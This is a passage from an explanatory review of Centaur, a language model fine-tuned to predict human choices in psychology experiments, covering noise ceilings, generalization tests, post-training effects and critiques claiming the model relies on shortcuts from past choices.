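No theory of gambles, however good, can score below 0.60 on this problem if it knows only the gamble. (The term "ceiling" refers to accuracy. In NLL it is a floor.)

This method doesn't work for most of Psych-101. By the 200th trial of a bandit task, each participant has a history of choices and payoffs that probably nobody else shares, so there are no repeated answers to compare. Binz and colleagues therefore estimated the ceiling for only two experiments, choices13k and a study of intertemporal choice (choosing between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later).

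In both studies, Centaur did substantially better than the supposed best possible prediction, because this ceiling applies only to models that ignore the rest of the session. If a participant has taken every gamble so far, the chance that they will take the next one may be far above 71%. Earlier answers are especially useful in the intertemporal study because, according to Oh and Gobet, the amounts offered on each trial depended on the participant's previous answer, to find the point where the two payments seemed equally good.

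Binz and colleagues then removed this advantage by prompting Centaur with each choice on its own. Its performance fell to about half of the estimated ceiling, level with the cognitive models.

This result bears on the fairness objection because Centaur's whole lead in these two experiments came from the participant's earlier trials, which the baselines (prospect theory and a standard formula for how people discount delayed payments) didn't use. Centaur was no better than the baselines at predicting how people in general respond to a given choice. It may still use the history in a way that no simple model could match, but showing this would require a comparison with a cognitive model that also has access to the history. The check covers two tasks in which each choice can be considered on its own, so it is weak evidence about learning tasks, where the baselines do use earlier outcomes.

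### Response times

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on something it had not been trained to predict, namely how long people take to respond. They relied on Hick's law, named after the psychologist W. E. Hick, which relates response time to uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the response probabilities:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of a choice between two options is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50%, but only 0.20 when the probabilities are 95% and 5%. According to Hick's law, response time increases linearly with entropy. If a model's probabilities reflect how uncertain people are, people should respond more slowly on trials where the model has high entropy.

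The researchers collected nearly four million response times from a subset of the experiments. For each model, they fitted a regression predicting the log of response time from the log of the model's entropy. The conditional R², the share of variation the regression explains, was 0.87 for Centaur, 0.75 for Llama and 0.77 for the cognitive models.

Conditional R² also counts the differences between groups that the regression allows for, such as some participants being slow throughout, so the figure of 0.87 doesn't mean that Centaur's uncertainty alone explains 87% of the variation in response times. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute values, which depend heavily on the details of the analysis. The preprint, which doesn't mention taking logarithms, gave 0.58 for Centaur, 0.40 for Llama and 0.38 for the cognitive models. Centaur had the highest value in both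 versions, so its probabilities seem to carry some information about when people hesitate.

### How large the model has to be

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, but Oh and Gobet found that a model less than a hundredth of that size can predict new participants in familiar experiments just as well. They averaged NLL over 38 tasks, counting each task equally, so their scores are not comparable with the 0.44 above, which is an average over responses. When they ran the released Centaur, it scored 0.524 on their measure.

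Fine-tuning improved predictions about ten times as much as increasing model size did. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 0.731 to 0.528 when fine-tuned with rank-16 adapters. The fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters was only 0.019 better than that. The larger models already predicted people better before fine-tuning, so they had less to gain. All fourteen fine-tuned models, even the one with 135 million parameters, beat the best model without fine-tuning, which had 14 billion.

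Raising the rank of the adapters, and so the number of trainable parameters, could make up for a smaller model:

| Adapter rank | Parameters needed to match Centaur |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 3 billion |
| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or 64 | 0.6 billion |

Centaur used adapters of rank 8 and 4-bit frozen parameters, while Oh and Gobet used 16-bit ones. A 70-billion-parameter model with larger adapters and higher precision might do better than 0.524, but Oh and Gobet did not train one. Their result is still useful to researchers with a limited budget, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about four hours to train on one A100, compared with five days for Centaur.

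Adding participants also helped less and less. Oh and Gobet trained the 14-billion-parameter model on a sixteenth of the data, or roughly 3,400 people, then doubled the amount four times to reach the full training set. The successive doublings brought gains of 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. By these figures, a sixteenth of the data provided about two-thirds of the total benefit of fine-tuning.

At rank 16, the eight Llama and Qwen models all scored between 0.509 and 0.537. Oh and Gobet think these scores may be close to the noise ceiling for the experiments, and suggest using such models to estimate the ceiling where estimating it from repeated answers fails. Theorists could then see how much predictable behavior their own models miss.

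A model's score is a lower bound on how much of the behavior is predictable. All fourteen models are transformers trained with the same loss and low-rank adapters, so they might all miss the same patterns. Psych-101 also doesn't link participants' data across experiments, so these models can't learn patterns in how one person behaves across tasks.

The diminishing returns also apply only to adding people, because every subset of the data contained all 160 experiments. Oh and Gobet did not measure the effect of adding more kinds of experiment, but they suspect it would help more than adding people, because the larger models clearly outperform the smaller ones on tasks that were not in the training data.

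## Predicting behavior in new experiments

A psychologist who wants to try out a new experiment on Centaur needs it to predict choices in a task that is missing from its training data. Binz and colleagues tested this with nine experiments from outside Psych-101. Three of them move progressively further from the training data, with a new cover story, a new structure and a new domain. Their NLLs were as follows (lower is better):

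| Experiment | Guessing | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets (new cover story) | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm (new structure) | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Law-school logic questions (new domain) | about 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive models had no data from the new experiments either, so Binz and colleagues used parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. No experiment in Psych-101 was similar enough to the logic questions, so that test has no cognitive model.

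### Magic carpets instead of spaceships

The carpet experiment is a version of the two-step task, which psychologists use to test whether people plan ahead or just repeat what has worked. In the usual version, participants look for treasure in space. On each trial they choose one of two spaceships, which takes them to one of two planets, and then ask one of the aliens there for treasure. Each spaceship has a usual destination but typically flies to the other planet on 30% of trips.

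Suppose that spaceship V usually flies to planet M, but this time it lands on planet S, where the participant finds treasure. A model-free learner repeats whatever choice came before a reward, so it takes V again. A model-based learner takes into account that the other spaceship, F, usually flies to S, so it switches to F to return to the planet where the treasure was.

The cognitive model for this task mixes the two kinds of learning:

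value of a spaceship = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

If the best alien on M is worth 0.4 and the best on S is worth 0.8, the model-based value is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52 for V and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68 for F. If past rewards have given V a model-free value of 0.6 and F a model-free value of 0.5, then with w = 0.5 the totals are 0.56 for V and 0.59 for F. A softmax turns these totals into choice probabilities, as in the bandit model.

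Psych-101 includes the spaceship story but no story about magic carpets. Centaur nevertheless scored 0.51 on the carpet version, almost the same as its 0.50 for new participants in the spaceship version. The cognitive model's score also barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.61, which is unsurprising because its equations contain nothing about spaceships or carpets. A researcher specifies which choice is which for the cognitive model, whereas Centaur has to infer this from the text.

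Centaur may not have to work out very much, though, because the record of choices and outcomes has the same form in both versions. Oh and Gobet also found that models like Centaur lose little accuracy in familiar experiments when the instructions are missing. The carpet test is good evidence that new vocabulary doesn't disrupt Centaur's predictions, but it isn't a demanding test of generalization.

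### A bandit with a third option

The Maggie's farm task adds a third option to the horizon task, a two-armed bandit in which the number of remaining plays varies. Psych-101 has bandits with two options and with more than three, but none with three.

Centaur's score of 0.42 corresponds to a typical probability of 66% for the option the person chose. Llama gave 54%, and the cognitive model, a Rescorla–Wagner learner, gave 38%, barely above the 33% from guessing. Yet the same cognitive model had beaten Centaur on the horizon task itself, scoring 0.36 to Centaur's 0.40 (lower is better).

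Binz and colleagues say only that the cognitive model did not generalize well. One possible reason is that its parameters depend on the size of the payoffs. With an inverse temperature of 0.1, a softmax assigns a probability of 88% to choosing an option worth 20 points more than the alternative, but only 55% to one worth 2 points more. A model with a parameter fitted to large payoffs would therefore predict almost random choices in a task with small ones. A psychologist studying Maggie's farm would refit the model to the new data, which would remove this problem. The score of 0.98 is a fair measure of how badly the old parameters transfer, but not of how well the equations can describe behavior in the new task.

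Most of Centaur's lead over the cognitive model also existed before fine-tuning. Llama was already 0.36 ahead, and training on Psych-101 added another 0.20. A language model that has never trained on the horizon task has no fixed inverse temperature to carry over, and it can infer from the transcript how large the payoffs are and how a participant responds to them.

### Logic questions

To test their model in a new domain, Binz and colleagues used data from a study of how well people judge their own performance. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) reports that study's results for 3,543 people, who answered 20 multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning similar to those in the admission test for American law schools.

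Each question has five options, so guessing scores ln 5, or 1.61. Centaur's 1.65 therefore looks slightly worse than guessing. But the average seems to include more than the questions. It covers 99,204 responses, which is exactly 28 for each of the 3,543 participants. In addition to the 20 answers, each participant gave four ratings before the test and the same four after it:

- how many of the 20 questions they would get, or had got, right
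- their percentile among all participants
- the difficulty of the test for themselves, from 0 to 10
- its difficulty for other people, from 0 to 10

These ratings have many more possible values than the questions do. If the percentile could be any whole number from 0 to 100, guessing on all 28 responses would score:

(20 × ln 5 + 2 × ln 21 + 2 × ln 101 + 4 × ln 11) / 28 ≈ 2.04

By this standard Centaur, at 1.65, clearly beats guessing, and Llama, at 1.92, beats it by a little. Centaur probably did better than guessing on the logic questions too, though this is harder to tell because Binz and colleagues report only the overall average. If it had only guessed on those questions, it would have needed an average of 1.75 on the ratings to reach 1.65 overall. That would be a very good score, because people's ratings varied widely. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a model that used how much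 each rating varied, but nothing about the individual, would score roughly 2.85 on them. Centaur could improve on that by using a person's earlier ratings and the popularity of round numbers, but probably not enough to reach 1.75.

The questions left limited room for improvement. Jansen and colleagues found that participants got 47% of them right. A model that assigned a probability of 47% to the correct answer on every question and split the rest evenly among the wrong options would score 1.42. To do much better, a model has to predict which questions people find hard and which wrong answers they tend to choose.

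### Six more experiments

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six other experiments but compared it only with other language models. Their significance tests can be converted into Cohen's d (0.2 is small and 0.5 medium):

| Experiment | Responses | Centaur's gain over Llama (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare | 90,695 | 0.49 |
| Economic games | 3,900 | 0.26 |
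| Learning which everyday objects bring rewards | 4,920 | 0.25 |
| Learning categories of everyday objects | 10,920 | 0.19 |
| How likely people are to do various everyday things | 78,116 | 0.06 |
| A long series of choices leading to a goal | 3,047 | 0.03 |

The gain was smallest for the series of choices, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). This is a little surprising, since Psych-101 has many tasks in which one choice affects the next situation. The gain was largest for moral dilemmas, which are poorly represented in Psych-101.

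Part of any gain from fine-tuning may come from learning the response format rather than how people behave. Fine-tuning teaches a model that only the permitted keys can follow the opening brackets. The base Llama model has to learn this from the transcript, so it is at a disadvantage early in a session. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same format but with random choices would show how much this matters.

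To check whether the new experiments were unfamiliar, Binz and colleagues used another language model to convert the text before each experiment's first choice into a list of numbers, then plotted the results on a map. They note in the preprint that most of the new experiments lay at the edges. However, the map reflects only this text, so two experiments can be far apart because their instructions use different words, even if people approach both in much the same way.

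### Results on Psych-201

Binz and colleagues (2026) used the new Psych-201 dataset to test Centaur more broadly, on tasks it had not trained on. Its predictions improved by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The 95% range is roughly 0.08 to 0.48, so the average gain is probably real but could be anywhere from very small to medium.

Oh and Gobet tested their fourteen smaller models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in the training data. In familiar experiments, size had made little difference after fine-tuning. In new ones it mattered a great deal:

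| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst of the eight Llama and Qwen models | 0.028 | 0.244 |
| Gain from a tenfold larger Qwen model, before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Same, after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Gain from a tenfold larger Llama model, before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Same, after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat the best model without fine-tuning | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

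The best model without fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 0.869 on the new experiments. The eight fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. A researcher with a new task may therefore do better with a larger base model than with a much smaller one fine-tuned on Psych-101.

A likely explanation is that a small model can learn how people behave in 160 particular experiments, but predicting behavior in an unfamiliar one draws on general knowledge from pretraining, and larger models have more of it. The largest model in each family was still clearly the best on the new experiments, and performance showed no sign of reaching a limit. Oh and Gobet therefore caution that nobody has validated their models' estimates of the noise ceiling for kinds of experiment outside Psych-101.

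There are no published cognitive models for Psych-201, so these results compare language models only with one another and don't show whether any would beat a specialist's model of a new task.

### Post-training makes predictions worse

Most people who use language models to stand in for human participants use assistants such as ChatGPT, which have gone through post-training. Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions, without fine-tuning any of them on human choices. Post-training made predictions worse in almost every comparison, and the most accurate model overall was a base model, Qwen2.5 72B. The average drop in Cohen's d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models.

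Overconfidence can explain at most part of the post-trained models' higher NLL. Suppose that 70% of people choose option A. A base model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average NLL of 0.61. An assistant that gives it 95% has an average NLL of 0.93, because it is badly wrong about the other 30% of people. Both models still rate A most likely, so they would predict people's choices equally accurately. But Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models were less accurate too, so post-training must also change which option a model rates most likely.

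The loss was largest in reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training for correct answers overwrites the typical human errors that a base model has learned from text. In the word-recognition example from Psych-201, a participant pressed the wrong key for "seaplane". A model trained to answer correctly would give that mistake a low probability.

The problem has grown with newer models. In the Qwen family, the average loss from instruction training was:

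| Generation | Loss in Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Newer generations of the base models, meanwhile, predicted people's behavior better than older ones. The effects are small and the trend comes from a single model family, but it suggests that better assistants don't necessarily simulate participants more accurately.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the new tasks in Psych-201 to find out whether post-training inevitably causes the loss or whether current methods are responsible. Centaur's gain on these tasks shows that further training can improve predictions when the aim is to match what people did, including their mistakes.

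### Personal details don't help much

Researchers often try to make a language model more human-like by telling it whom to imitate. To test this, Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available.

This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's choices. The effect ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02 in Cohen's d. The effect was no better in experiments on children and adolescents, where age is known to affect behavior.

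Earlier studies had found that such descriptions can make a model's answers resemble those of a population. The two findings are compatible. If telling a model that it is 70 years old makes its answers more cautious, their average may move closer to the average for older people, even though many individual 70-year-olds are not cautious. After a hundred choices, the transcript also gives more direct evidence of how cautious this participant is, so their age adds little.

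The test used models that had never been trained on personal details paired with experimental choices. A model fine-tuned on such pairs might learn which details matter in which task.

### More extreme behavior

An experiment can also be new because it makes people behave more extremely than anyone in the training data did. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) argue in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* that the usual tests miss this. When researchers hold out data at random, most of the held-out cases lie between cases in the training data, so a model can succeed by interpolation. Extrapolation, or predicting beyond the range of the training data, is harder.

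In an imaginary study of sleep loss, a model trained on data about how people perform with no sleep loss and with severe sleep loss can predict performance with moderate sleep loss by choosing a value in between. But if the severe condition is the missing one, a model that relies on similarity will predict about the same performance as in the moderate condition, while someone with a theory that performance falls with each lost hour will predict worse performance.

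Their first real dataset had 777 descriptions of diseases, with people's ratings of how severe each disease was. They ran each description through a small language model and fitted a regression from the resulting numbers to the ratings, much as the 2023 CENTaUR did for choices. They then held out a third of the diseases in different ways:

- With a random third held out, the predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.7.
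- With the most severe or the least severe third held out, the predictions were badly wrong, and the average trend in them reversed.

Some loss is inevitable in the second test because sorting diseases by their ratings puts those with unusually high ratings, including some that are high by chance, in the same held-out group. Even a correct theory would underestimate their ratings. But chance alone would not normally reverse a trend.

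Schlegelmilch and Dome also predicted brain activity during the two-step task from sentences that contained only the trial number, such as "This is trial 1". With random trials held out, the typical correlation was about 0.6. Brain activity is similar on neighboring trials, so the regression could fill in the missing ones. When the trials with the highest activity were missing from training, the correlation fell to zero.

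A similar regression predicted 72% of choices in the horizon task correctly, but it greatly exaggerated how much people's choices depend on the number of plays left, which is the effect the experiment was designed to measure. A model can therefore predict choices fairly well on average and still be wrong about the effect a psychologist wants to study.

None of these tests used Centaur. Their language models were much smaller and stayed frozen, whereas Centaur's adapters change the processing in every layer, and it was trained on many more tasks. Still, the distinction helps in judging Centaur's results. Maggie's farm, with three options, lies between the two-option bandits in Psych-101 and those with four or more. The carpet experiment differs from the training data mainly in its wording. According to Oh and Gobet, no one has tested whether models trained on Psych-101 can predict behavior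 in conditions that produce more extreme outcomes than any in the dataset.

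## What information the predictions use

A prediction score does not show which parts of a transcript a model relied on. In a slot-machine task, Centaur might predict the next choice from what each machine has paid so far, as a participant would when choosing. It might also predict fairly well from the sequence of key presses alone. The difference matters to a psychologist who wants to test new payoffs on the model, because a model that depended only on key presses would make the same predictions whatever the machines paid.

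### Four parts of a transcript

Oh and Gobet divide a transcript into instructions, stimuli (what the participant sees before choosing), feedback and past choices. Researchers can then run an ablation, which means removing some of these parts and measuring how much worse the predictions become. In one Psych-101 experiment, participants forecast the weather from cards, pressing S for fine and T for rain. One trial would look roughly like this in five versions of the prompt:

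| Version | Text of the trial |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | `You see card 1 and card 2. You press <<S>>. Correct, it is fine.` |
| No instructions | The same, but without the explanation at the start of the session |
| Content masked | `You see some cards. You press <<S>>. Feedback is given.` |
| History only | `You press <<S>>.` |
| Choices only | `<<S>>` |

The content-masked and history-only versions begin with a single line listing the permitted keys.

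The shortcut hypothesis is that past choices carry nearly all the information a model uses to predict the next one. A shortcut, in this sense, is a regularity that helps prediction in the test data without the model having processed the task as a participant would. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is an equation:

P(next choice | instructions, stimuli, feedback, past choices) = P(next choice | past choices)

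If this holds, cutting a transcript down to its choices does not make the predictions worse. A weaker form of the claim is that the model needs the surrounding sentences to track its position in the transcript but does not use what they report. The content-masked version tests this weaker form because it keeps the sentences but removes what they report.

The hypothesis is plausible because people have habits, such as pressing the same key again, and because their choices partly reveal the rewards that led to them. In a sample transcript from Binz and colleagues, a participant presses C and loses 8 points, then presses B twice. Someone who saw only the letters C, B, B could guess that C had gone badly and that B was likely to come next.

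### Predictions without the task

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur on four experiments. In two of them, they cut the prompt to little more than the permitted keys and the past choices. This removed every payoff from a bandit task with 30 options, and it removed the cues from a task in which people make judgments based on several cues. Without those cues, a participant would have nothing to judge. Even with these reduced prompts, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did.

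Xie and Zhu also tested Centaur with the task kept but the past choices removed, so that it had to predict each choice in isolation. In a task where people choose between products by their ratings, for example, it did worse than the cognitive models. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task.

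The second result is weak evidence that Centaur uses a shortcut. Like the noise-ceiling test, it shows that Centaur relies on a participant's earlier behavior, but a model can do that and still use information about the task. Psychologists also rely on earlier behavior when they fit a learning rate to a participant.

The first result is more troubling, because no participant could do either task from a list of their own key presses. But beating a cognitive model doesn't show that the predictions are as accurate as they are with the full prompt. The next study has the same problem.

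### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, borrowed a test from research on reading comprehension. Language models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions without the passage they are about, because the answers contain accidental cues. After fine-tuning, a model may favor "all of the above" because that answer was often right in the training data. If a model beats guessing without the information needed for the task, it must be using something else.

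They picked the four tasks on which Centaur best captures human behavior and changed the prompts in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a misleading order. The results were:

- With only the choices, Centaur significantly outperformed the cognitive models on two of the four tasks.
- Without instructions, and also with the misleading order, it outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks and Llama without fine-tuning on two.
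- With the full prompt, it did significantly better than in any of the three altered versions, on every task.

Based on the last result, Liu and Ding accept that Centaur remains sensitive to context, but they suggest that the full prompts may also have helped because they resemble its training data. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

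Oh and Gobet later ran Centaur on the same four tasks with similar changes, and their raw scores show how little a win over the cognitive models can mean. These are NLLs, so lower is better:

| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Full prompt | No instructions | History only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 30 options | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |
| Judgment from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
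| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning with changing goals | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

In the gardening task, Centaur does no better than guessing when it has only the history of past choices. It still beats the cognitive model by a wide margin because that model does worse than guessing. In the judgment task, Centaur loses about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing when the prompt contains only the history, and it does no better than the cognitive model. Past choices alone do help predict behavior in the bandit task and the reinforcement-learning task, where Centaur keeps about half of its advantage.

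Removing the instructions, by contrast, makes predictions only slightly worse in any of the four tasks. A reader can often work out the rules from the rest of the transcript, so this result is less damning than it would be if only the instructions gave them. In the gardening task, participants accept or reject trees for planting. On a typical trial, the participant presses J and learns that they got 0 points and would have got 50 by accepting the tree. This makes it clear that J means "reject" and that the aim is to collect points.

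A better test would use an experiment whose instructions contain information that the trials leave out. Another experiment Oh and Gobet tested comes close. Participants travel through a subway network, and each trial lists the neighboring stations to the north, east, south and west. Only the instructions specify which key goes in which direction. Removing the instructions raised Centaur's NLL from 1.16 to 1.46, about two-thirds of the way to the NLL for guessing among the five keys (1.61). This suggests that Centaur uses instructions when it can't get the information in them elsewhere, though one experiment can't establish that it does so in general.

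### The order to output J

The misleading order received the most attention in the press. Liu and Ding replaced each task's instructions with an order to always output the character J after the marker that opens a response, whatever came before or after it, and to ignore any constraints of meaning or grammar. They then measured how much probability Centaur gave to the participants' actual choices, which were often not the correct answers. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* described the test differently, reporting that the researchers had added the instruction "Please choose option A" to multiple-choice questions and that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers.

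In their view, a model that understood the order would have predicted J every time. But Centaur was trained only to predict what people would do next, not to obey orders. In this test, the order came before a real participant's session, in which that person kept pressing other keys. After five presses of J and five of I, a psychologist asked to predict the eleventh press would reasonably conclude that this person is not following the order.

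The order also differs from the instructions in Psych-101, which tell participants to press keys rather than output characters. A fairer test would look only at the first response, before the transcript contains any evidence of disobedience. If Centaur gave J no extra probability even then, that would be good evidence that it ignores instructions of this kind. The reported results can't show this because they are averages over whole sessions.

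Live Science also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study. Burr notes that the critique covers only four tasks and that Centaur still does best with the full prompt, but he thinks it is enough to shift the burden of proof. That seems fair for the two critiques together. They show that scores can stay high after changes that would leave a participant not knowing what to do, but not how much of Centaur's accuracy across Psych-101 depends on past choices.

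### Twenty-seven experiments

Oh and Gobet tried to answer that question with a larger set of experiments. They left out most memory tasks, because replacing the word to be remembered with "a word" destroys the task. They also left out experiments where the score for guessing has no clear definition, which brought the number to 27. For each experiment and each version of the prompt they calculated retention:

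retention = (ln k − NLL with the altered prompt) / (ln k − NLL with the full prompt)

As before, ln k is the score from guessing among k options. Retention is 1 if altering the prompt leaves the model's score unchanged, 0 if the score is the same as guessing, and negative if it is worse than guessing. Suppose that guessing between two options scores 0.693, and the model scores 0.44 with the full prompt and 0.50 with the altered one. Retention is then (0.693 − 0.50) / (0.693 − 0.44) = 0.193 / 0.253, or about 0.76, so the model keeps roughly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

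The headline results are averages over eight of their fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, all much smaller than Centaur. They also list Centaur's own NLL for every experiment, and the last two columns here come from applying the formula to those rounded scores:

| Prompt | Eight smaller models, mean | Centaur, mean | Centaur, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
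| Content masked | −0.12 | −0.21 | 0.48 |
| History only | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.24 |

On average, removing the instructions does little harm to the predictions, but masking the content of the stimuli and feedback ruins them. Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to the masking and reject both forms of the shortcut hypothesis. The pattern was the same for all eight models, and Centaur's averages were similar, so the result is unlikely to depend on their use of smaller models.

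The medians are much less extreme than the averages. In the median experiment of the 27, Centaur keeps about half of its advantage over guessing when the content is masked and about a quarter when it has only the history. The averages are negative because a few experiments have very large losses, some of which have little to do with how people decide.

In one version of the two-step task, for example, participants choose between spaceships V and X on some trials and D and M on others. The masked prompt omits which pair is on offer, which a human participant would also need to know. Guessing among all four keys scores ln 4, or 1.39, but the formula's baseline is the score for guessing between two, 0.69. Centaur's score of 1.18 therefore counts as far worse than guessing, with a retention of −2.3, even though it is better than guessing among all four keys.

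How much past choices help prediction depends mainly on whether the options stay the same from trial to trial. In a bandit task with four machines whose payoffs drift, Centaur keeps 78% of its advantage when given only past choices, since people tend to stay with a machine for a while. In choices13k it keeps about half, probably because participants choose between the same two gambles several times in a row. Past choices alone don't help in the gardening, weather and product tasks, where each trial presents something new. In the product task, Centaur's NLL rises from 0.06 to 0.74, slightly worse than guessing.

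The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore false as a general account of these models, but it is not far wrong for some bandit tasks. It makes sense, then, that Xie and Zhu, who studied a bandit task, found so much information in the choices. Gobet did not test the opposite case, in which the model has the task but not the past choices, so that result doesn't contradict the finding that Centaur also needs the history.

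Some of the loss may also come from how unusual the altered prompts are, since no transcript in Psych-101 describes a participant winning "some points". In the subway experiment and one of the bandit tasks, the smaller models did better when the trials contained only the choices than when they also contained the masked sentences. In two other experiments, they did better with masked sentences than with the real sentences but no instructions. In all four cases, the prompt with more text gave worse predictions. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models treat a placeholder as a real value or interpret the stimuli as belonging to a different task.

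### Shuffling the trials

A model could depend on the content of the stimuli and still use it in a way that makes no sense for the task. To check for this, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials in a session into 50 random orders for each prediction and measured how much the prediction for the next trial changed.

The test used two experiments that differ in whether the order of earlier trials is informative. In the odd-one-out task, the order should not help a model predict choices, because the sets of three objects are random and there is no feedback. In the intertemporal-choice study, the order is informative because each offer depends on the previous answer. Changing the order hardly affected the fine-tuned models' predictions in the first task but did affect them in the second.

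The odd-one-out result is evidence against a crude shortcut in which a model predicts that people will repeat their recent choices whatever the task. But a model that ignored the earlier trials altogether would also pass this test. In the intertemporal study, shuffling produces a series of offers that the real procedure could never have generated, so the predictions might have changed only because the transcript had become unusual. Oh and Gobet had only one experiment with independent trials to work with, because the trials in most Psych-101 experiments depend on one another.

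### Simulated people who care only about rewards

All these tests remove something from a model's input to find out what the model uses. Drawing conclusions about people from the results is a further step that may not be justified. For example, if a model predicts choices in a bandit task almost as well without the payoffs, one might infer that the participants largely ignored them.

Hanbo Xie, who also co-wrote the shortcut paper, tested this step in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) with simulated participants, for whom the right answer is known. Xie programmed them to play four machines with drifting payoffs. In the most extreme condition, they had no habits. They updated their estimate of each machine's value with the usual learning rule and picked the best one, apart from an occasional random choice.

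Xie then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these sessions in the same way as Centaur. The model reached an NLL of 0.392 with the payoffs included, and a second copy trained on the choices alone reached 0.475. Guessing would score 1.386. By Oh and Gobet's formula, retention was 0.92, even though the simulated people's decisions depended only on rewards and a little chance. Their choices contained some information about the payoffs, which the model could use to make predictions.

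In a second test, the model that had trained with payoffs received each participant's real choices combined with the payoffs of somebody else. Xie compared it with the true rule, meaning the program that had generated the choices. Converted into the typical probability given to the participant's actual choice, the results were:

| | Real payoffs | Somebody else's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 70% | 9% |
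| Fine-tuned Llama | 68% | 56% |

Llama predicts almost as well as the true rule when given the real payoffs. When the payoffs are wrong, the true rule's accuracy drops sharply, but Llama's barely changes. A psychologist who saw only the second row would greatly underestimate how much these simulated people relied on rewards.

In the same task, a simple cognitive model, the Rescorla–Wagner learner, predicted choices less well than Llama, but its probabilities changed more like those of the true rule when the payoffs changed. In a second task, with rewards spread over a grid of 25 squares, Llama did better than the simple model on both measures.

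The size of the effect also depended on how Xie altered the payoffs. Replacing them all with a constant 50 points worsened the true rule's predictions only about half as much as substituting another participant's payoffs. In one condition, deleting the rewards raised a small network's NLL by 0.257 even though the simulated participants ignored rewards completely, so the increase must have come from the unfamiliar input. Unfamiliar input could also explain part of the collapse that Oh and Gobet found when they masked the content.

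Xie's models were each trained on one simple task, so their results don't apply directly to Centaur. But training a new model on the reduced transcripts, as Xie did, would also solve a problem with the tests on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet altered the prompts only after training, so the format was unfamiliar to the models. Their smallest Qwen model takes little compute to train, so someone could fine-tune it on Psych-101 with the content masked and measure how well past choices predict people's behavior once the format is familiar.

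## Simulating whole experimental sessions

In almost every test so far, the model predicted one choice at a time from a real participant's earlier choices. A psychologist who wants to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone has no such data, so the model has to generate every choice in the session. In an open-loop simulation, a program samples each choice from the model's probabilities, works out the payoff from the rules of the task, and adds both to the transcript before the next choice.

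The probability of a whole session is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so a model that assigned exactly the right probabilities after every possible history would also simulate people perfectly. But a model can have a good average NLL without coming close to this.

### A rule that never adapts

In a reversal-learning task, one slot machine pays on 80% of plays and the other on 20%. Partway through, the two rates swap without warning, and people usually change machines within several trials. Namazova and colleagues use this task to show how a very simple rule can predict people's choices well but simulate their behavior badly.

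Suppose a participant repeats their last choice on 90% of trials. A rule that always gives a repetition 90%, whatever the machines have paid, scores:

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Guessing would score 0.69. The rule appears to adapt because its predictions follow the choices of a participant who is adapting. Once the participant has moved to the better machine, the rule predicts that machine too, and it is badly wrong only on trials where the participant switches.

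In an open-loop simulation, a participant following the same rule plays a machine ten times on average before switching, regardless of the payoffs, and so is as likely to leave the better machine as the worse one. If each simulated participant starts on a random machine, about half will be playing the better machine at any time before or after the reversal.

A more sophisticated model can also simulate people inaccurately when its own choices produce histories unlike those in its training data. Centaur was trained only on transcripts of real people, few of whom would keep playing a losing machine for 20 trials. If a simulated participant does this by chance, the transcript starts to look like that of someone who never switches, and a model that infers habits from earlier choices may predict that the participant will stay with the same machine. Such errors hardly affect the NLL on human data,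 where these histories are rare.

### Simulations by the Centaur team

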